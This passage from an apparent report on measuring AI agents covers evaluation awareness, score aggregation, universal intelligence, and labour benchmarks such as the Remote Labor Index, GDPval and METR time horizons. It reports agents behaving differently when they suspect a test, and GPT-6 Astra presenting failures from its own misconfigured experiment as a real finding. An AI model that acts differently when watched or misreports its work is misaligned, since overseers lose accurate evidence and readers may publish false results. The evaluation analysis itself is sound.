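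To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, an evaluator can run the same tasks with and without a sign that they are tests, as peralice did. Suppose an agent recognises 40% of the ordinary versions as tests and succeeds on 70% of them. With an explicit notice, it recognises 90% and succeeds on 60%. If the notice affects the agent only by making it recognise the test, then

U_T − U_O = (0.60 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.40) = −0.20

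The agent therefore does 20 points worse when it believes it is in a test. Without that belief it would succeed on about 78% of the tasks, since 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.78. The estimate depends on knowing how often the agent recognises a test, which is hard to measure if the agent doesn't say when it does. The estimate is also wrong if the notice works partly as an instruction to behave well.

The evaluator should also check how often the agent suspects that real work is a test. If Fable 5.2 doubted that suppliers were real as often in use as in the simulation, q and r would be equal, and its score would be an unbiased estimate of its earnings in use. But its owner would still be paying too much for stock, and the agent would treat some real customers' complaints as test questions.

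## Combining scores from different tasks

Even reliable scores may not show which of two agents is better overall, because different tests often have different winners, as AIDE²'s outside benchmarks did. A buyer who wants one agent for several kinds of work therefore has to weigh one result against another. An average of the scores depends on the units they are measured in, so it is not a neutral way to do this.

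Suppose agent A passes 90% of a set of software tests and earns $1,000 running a shop, while agent B passes 60% of the tests and earns $4,000. An evaluator could bring the profits onto roughly the same scale as the pass rates by dividing them by some large sum, but the choice of sum decides the winner:

| Profit divided by | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70 | B |
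| $10,000 | (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.60 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.50 | Tie |
| $20,000 | (0.90 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475 | (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40 | A |

Preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of a utility function. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Changing b moves the zero and changing a changes the unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but measure the same temperature. If the refund firm multiplied all its values by ten, it would still prefer having no agent. On a single task, these choices never affect the ranking. When scores from two tasks are combined, the relative size of the units determines how much profit on one task makes up for a failed test on the other, and preferences within each task don't determine that.

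Moving a score's zero point doesn't affect how agents rank on a plain average if they attempt the same tasks, because it adds the same amount to each agent's average. It can change the ranking under a geometric mean, which evaluators sometimes use because changing a score's unit doesn't affect the ranking. The geometric mean of pass rate and profit is √(0.9 × 1,000) = 30 for A and √(0.6 × 4,000) ≈ 49 for B. But if both shops started with $10,000 and the evaluator uses final balances instead of profits, A ranks first, with about 99 to B's 92.

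Averaging the agents' ranks avoids both problems, but the order of A and B can then depend on a third agent that the buyer may have no interest in. When only A and B are compared, each wins one task, so they tie. If a third agent passes 70% of the tests and earns $500, A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 2. If the third agent instead passes 50% and earns $2,000, A's average rank is 2 and B's is 1.5.

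The divisor implies a price for each test passed. If the tests were 100 real bugs, dividing profit by $5,000 would value each repair at $50. A's repairs and profit would together be worth $5,500, and B's $7,000. At $100 per repair both agents are worth $10,000, and at $200 A leads by $19,000 to $16,000. An evaluator who knows what a repair is worth to the buyer can therefore choose a sensible divisor. Dividing by a convenient number, such as the highest profit on the leaderboard, sets a price without anyone having considered what a repair is worth.

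The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks first in a published index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Even an agreed index may not show how much better one agent is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring this requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis finds no measure of AI capability with this property. A model that scores 166 may well be better than one that scores 164, but the improvement could be larger or smaller than that from 162 to 164.

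### A weight for every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a single number for the general ability of any agent, whether machine, human or animal. It combines the agent's results in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
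- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. It includes the task's goal, because it determines what earns a reward. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost certainly has no short program.
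- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The cap on total reward gives all environments a common range and provides a way to compare early and late success. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle and another that averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores, then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards, but this requires choosing a discount rate. With the cap, each environment's definition determines how much early and late rewards count, and the sum includes environments that favour either kind of agent.

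The measure favors breadth. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score lower than a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. To see why, suppose only two environments existed, a guessing game and chess, with invented complexities of 5 and 15 bits. A specialist that gets the full reward at chess and nothing in the guessing game scores 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. A generalist that gets half the reward in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × 2^(−5), or 1/64, 512 times as much.

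### Objections to universal intelligence

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. But the length appears in the exponent of a task's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 5 bits and the guessing game 15. The specialist would then score 2,048 times as much as the generalist.

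Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They suggest allowing only simple machines, and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may be true of agents that do well in nearly every environment, but when agents have different strengths, the reference machine can decide which ranks higher, much as the divisor did for A and B.

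Another objection is that simple environments dominate the sum. The weights of all environments add up to a finite total, so the weights of the most complex ones must shrink towards zero. A realistic refund desk, with its customers, fraudsters and payment system, would take a long program to simulate, so it would get almost no weight.

Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that reason in this way. This is a good argument when the agent knows nothing about its environment, but a firm that needs a refund agent knows a lot about the environment its agent will work in. The firm would do better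 to weight tasks by how often its customers bring them.

No one can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are defining intelligence, not offering a practical test. They compare their definition to that of randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although a real test can look for only some patterns.

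A practical version would test the agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure, such as one that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, uses such a measure for letter sequences, rating "a, d, g, j" at 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" at 12. Legg and Hutter warn that an agent tested on a fixed list of environments could cheat by learning how the evaluator generates the list, so the practical version needs held-out tasks as much as any other benchmark.

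Bruce Edmonds used David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem to raise a more basic objection. Roughly, the theorem holds that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, after three zeros in a row, as many possible sequences continue with a zero as with a one. If all sequences are equally likely, a predictor that relies on the pattern is right half the time, like one that guesses at random. Under that assumption, no agent could be generally better than another.

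Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. For example, if the sequence 0000 has a weight of 1/4 and 0001 has a weight of 1/16, a predictor that outputs 0 after seeing 000 is right 80% of the time. They accept that a different theorem might still limit how well any computable agent can score, but they know of none.

The reply succeeds, but it makes the whole result depend on the weights, because whether an agent is better on average depends on a view of which tasks matter more. Builders of commercial benchmarks usually base the weights on economic value. Profit is one possible unit, although the tests with simulated and real businesses showed how much it can leave out. Other benchmarks count accepted work, expert preferences or hours of human labour.

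### Accepted work: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe its design in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. The projects include product animations, music arrangements and interior designs. On average, they took the freelancers 29 hours and cost the clients $600. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges, told to think like a reasonable client, compare its work with the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

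When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Its lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years. The rate rose much sooner. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap between 41.3% and 21% on 240 projects is about five standard errors, even without pairing the results by project, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

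Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The benchmark's creators later gave them more time and software, and the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from a stronger harness. The extra time and software weren't enough on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%.

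The automation rate counts every project equally, regardless of price. If nine projects are worth $100 each and one is worth $5,100, an agent that completes only the nine cheap ones has an automation rate of 90% but has done 15% of the work by value. The rate also gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. This is appropriate when the client would reject such work, but not when the client could easily finish it.

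To see what the rise could mean for a client, suppose the client sends every $600 project to the agent first, spends $50 checking the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. If p is the automation rate, the average cost, leaving out delays and the agent's fee, is

50 + (1 − p) × 600

At 2.5% this is $635, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. At 41.3% it is about $402. The client starts to save money at 8.3%, which is also the rate for Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise good work and that the index's judges would agree.

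### Expert preference: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Its 44 occupations come from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and people in them do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

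By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points if only wins count, but by three if ties count as wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because some of the professionals' work may leave little room for improvement. That is reasonable for a buyer who only needs work as good as a professional's, but one who wants better work should count only wins.

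A preference also doesn't show how much better or worse the agent's work was. Suppose each of GPT-5.2 Pro's wins is worth $10 more than the professional's work, and each of its losses is worth $100 less. Over 100 tasks, 60 wins gain $600 and 26 losses cost $2,600, so replacing the professional would lose $20 per task on average. If each loss were worth only $10 less, the same win rate would mean an average gain of $3.40 per task.

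Choosing which occupations to include is another way of weighting tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject choosing them by share of economic output because, they argue, AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government and real estate. *JobBench* is instead based on which parts of their work people want to automate. An investor, an economist and an office worker could each reasonably prefer a different one of these three approaches, and the same agent might not score best under all of them.

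### Human working time: METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, use human time as the common unit. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve of success against task length. A curve of this type has the form

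p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and s determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

Combining scores from different tasks lets evaluators compare models that could not usefully take the same test. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that the original study put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same plot as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. A benchmark difficult for one of them would be useless for measuring the other.

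The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In a November 2026 report on the capabilities that matter for AI research, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A rise from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months would be a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

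A model with a horizon of 27 hours may still fail too often to be trusted with a day's work. If s is 1 in the formula above, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. If s is 2, it reaches 99% on tasks of about 2.7 hours. These values of s are illustrative, but they show that two models with the same horizon can differ greatly in reliability. The refund firm, which loses money on an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, would need to know much more than the horizon.

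The unit also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This may hold well within one kind of work and fail between kinds. Brand and Burnham's review gives these figures for February 2026, including APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law:

| Benchmark | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
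| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

Models did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks. Part of the difference comes from grading, since APEX-Agents uses a rubric and GDPval uses expert preferences. The APEX-Agents tasks also come with many irrelevant files, and their designers revised them to be harder for models.

Human time doesn't measure economic value either. The freelance projects cost about $21 per hour of work, while Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than a $600 project. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so its trend may not hold for other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people still share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

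### How much human work the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks to see which kinds of work they represent. A language model matched each of 10,288 sampled tasks to the US government's classifications of occupations and work activities. Human annotators agreed with these matches about 90% of the time.

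Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 work domains (56.5%), which are job families such as legal work or management, and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous because a category counts as covered if even one task matches it. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7% of domains, but that figure is based on only nine of its projects and probably understates its range.

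*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* found that benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. According to a summary of the study, US employers pay managers $1,326 billion a year, more than twice what they pay workers in computing and mathematics. The most common skills in the benchmarks were getting information and working with computers. The benchmarks largely left out interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

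Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that much of this pattern arises because benchmark designers find it convenient to choose work with clear instructions and easily checked results. If so, the missing tasks are likely to be harder to specify and grade than the included ones, and an agent's average score on existing benchmarks may overstate how well it would do on the missing tasks.

Reweighting can correct for part of the imbalance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of programming tasks and 30% of office tasks. It would score 75% on a benchmark that is nine-tenths programming and one-tenth office work, but would succeed on only 40% of tasks in a firm where four-fifths of the work is office work and the rest is programming. An evaluator who has separate results for each kind of work can calculate the 40% from the same runs. Reweighting can't show how the agent would perform in the ten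 job families that had no tasks.

### Epoch's test on its own work

A benchmark can cover the right occupations and still leave out what makes the work difficult. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent one set of instructions and grade one delivery. Employees can usually ask what a client meant, show a draft and revise it. They also have to know the firm's policies and strategy, which these tasks omit. Brand and Burnham therefore expected progress on the benchmarks to bring real benefits, but mainly by letting people delegate separate pieces of work. People would spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

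Epoch AI later ran a more realistic test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

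In one especially misleading failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check the setup could have published a false result, so this mistake matters far more than one missed rubric item would suggest.

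The 65% itself averages easy and difficult items, but an employee's work normally has to meet all of them. If a task had 20 items and an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Real items aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher. Still, an agent's average score can rise for a long time before it completes many tasks, and the number of completed tasks can then rise quickly.

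In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even the highest general score available therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular job. The models could still have been useful to Epoch, since flawed work can save time if someone checks it.

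The choice of tasks also makes a negative result more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always look unready on the remaining tasks, even if they have taken over much of Epoch's work. A record of the removed tasks would show that progress better than the average score.

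### Benchmark progress and human ratings

Epoch's test covers one organisation and a few models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare benchmark scores with people's preferences more broadly. They asked ten agents to turn the same Nvidia base language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. The researchers then tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks. People also compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written them.

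To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers measured each assistant's progress from the base model towards Instruct, Nvidia's own finished version:

g = 100 × (s_assistant − s_base) / (s_Instruct − s_base)

where s is the score on one benchmark. The base model is always at 0 and Instruct at 100. This fixes the zero and the unit, but it makes a raw point worth more where the two reference models are close together: 8 points of progress if they are 12.5 points apart, and 2 if they are 50 apart. For this reason the researchers used only the 12 capability benchmarks on which Instruct led by more than 10 points. They then took the median of the 12 results, which limits the effect of any one benchmark.

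Across the ten assistants, median progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. An assistant's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about two places. With only ten assistants, the correlation is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.9. Benchmark progress was therefore probably a useful guide to what people preferred, but the experiment can't show how useful.

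The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, in which a language model rates chat answers, but only 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The assistant trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, compared with 21.7 for Instruct, but came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of space for an answer. The long reasoning helped it in the competition but annoyed people who asked ordinary questions.

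Human ratings aren't a neutral standard either. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Before any adjustment, Instruct was rated 1,182 and the best agent-trained assistant, which GPT-6 Astra trained, was rated 1,161. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the two were level. Whether to adjust depends on why people chose the longer answers. If the extra detail helped them, the adjustment removes real utility, but if it only impressed them, the adjustment makes the ratings more accurate. The voters were also judging chat answers, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether an assistant could do a job.

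In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten assistants gained on Instruct in the adjusted human ratings, but the median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points. The correlation between the changes in benchmark progress and in human ratings was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero for ten assistants. A benchmark that ranks finished models reasonably well can therefore be a poor guide to whether an update improved one of them.

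The two measures can give opposite results, as they did for the assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It gained 68 points on Instruct in the human ratings but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format that the graders expected. A developer who relied on the benchmark median would therefore have rejected the update largely because of formatting. The assistant's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much help a model gives with harmful requests, also rose from 2.6 to 24.5, and a developer who relied on the votes would have released the update without noticing this new risk.
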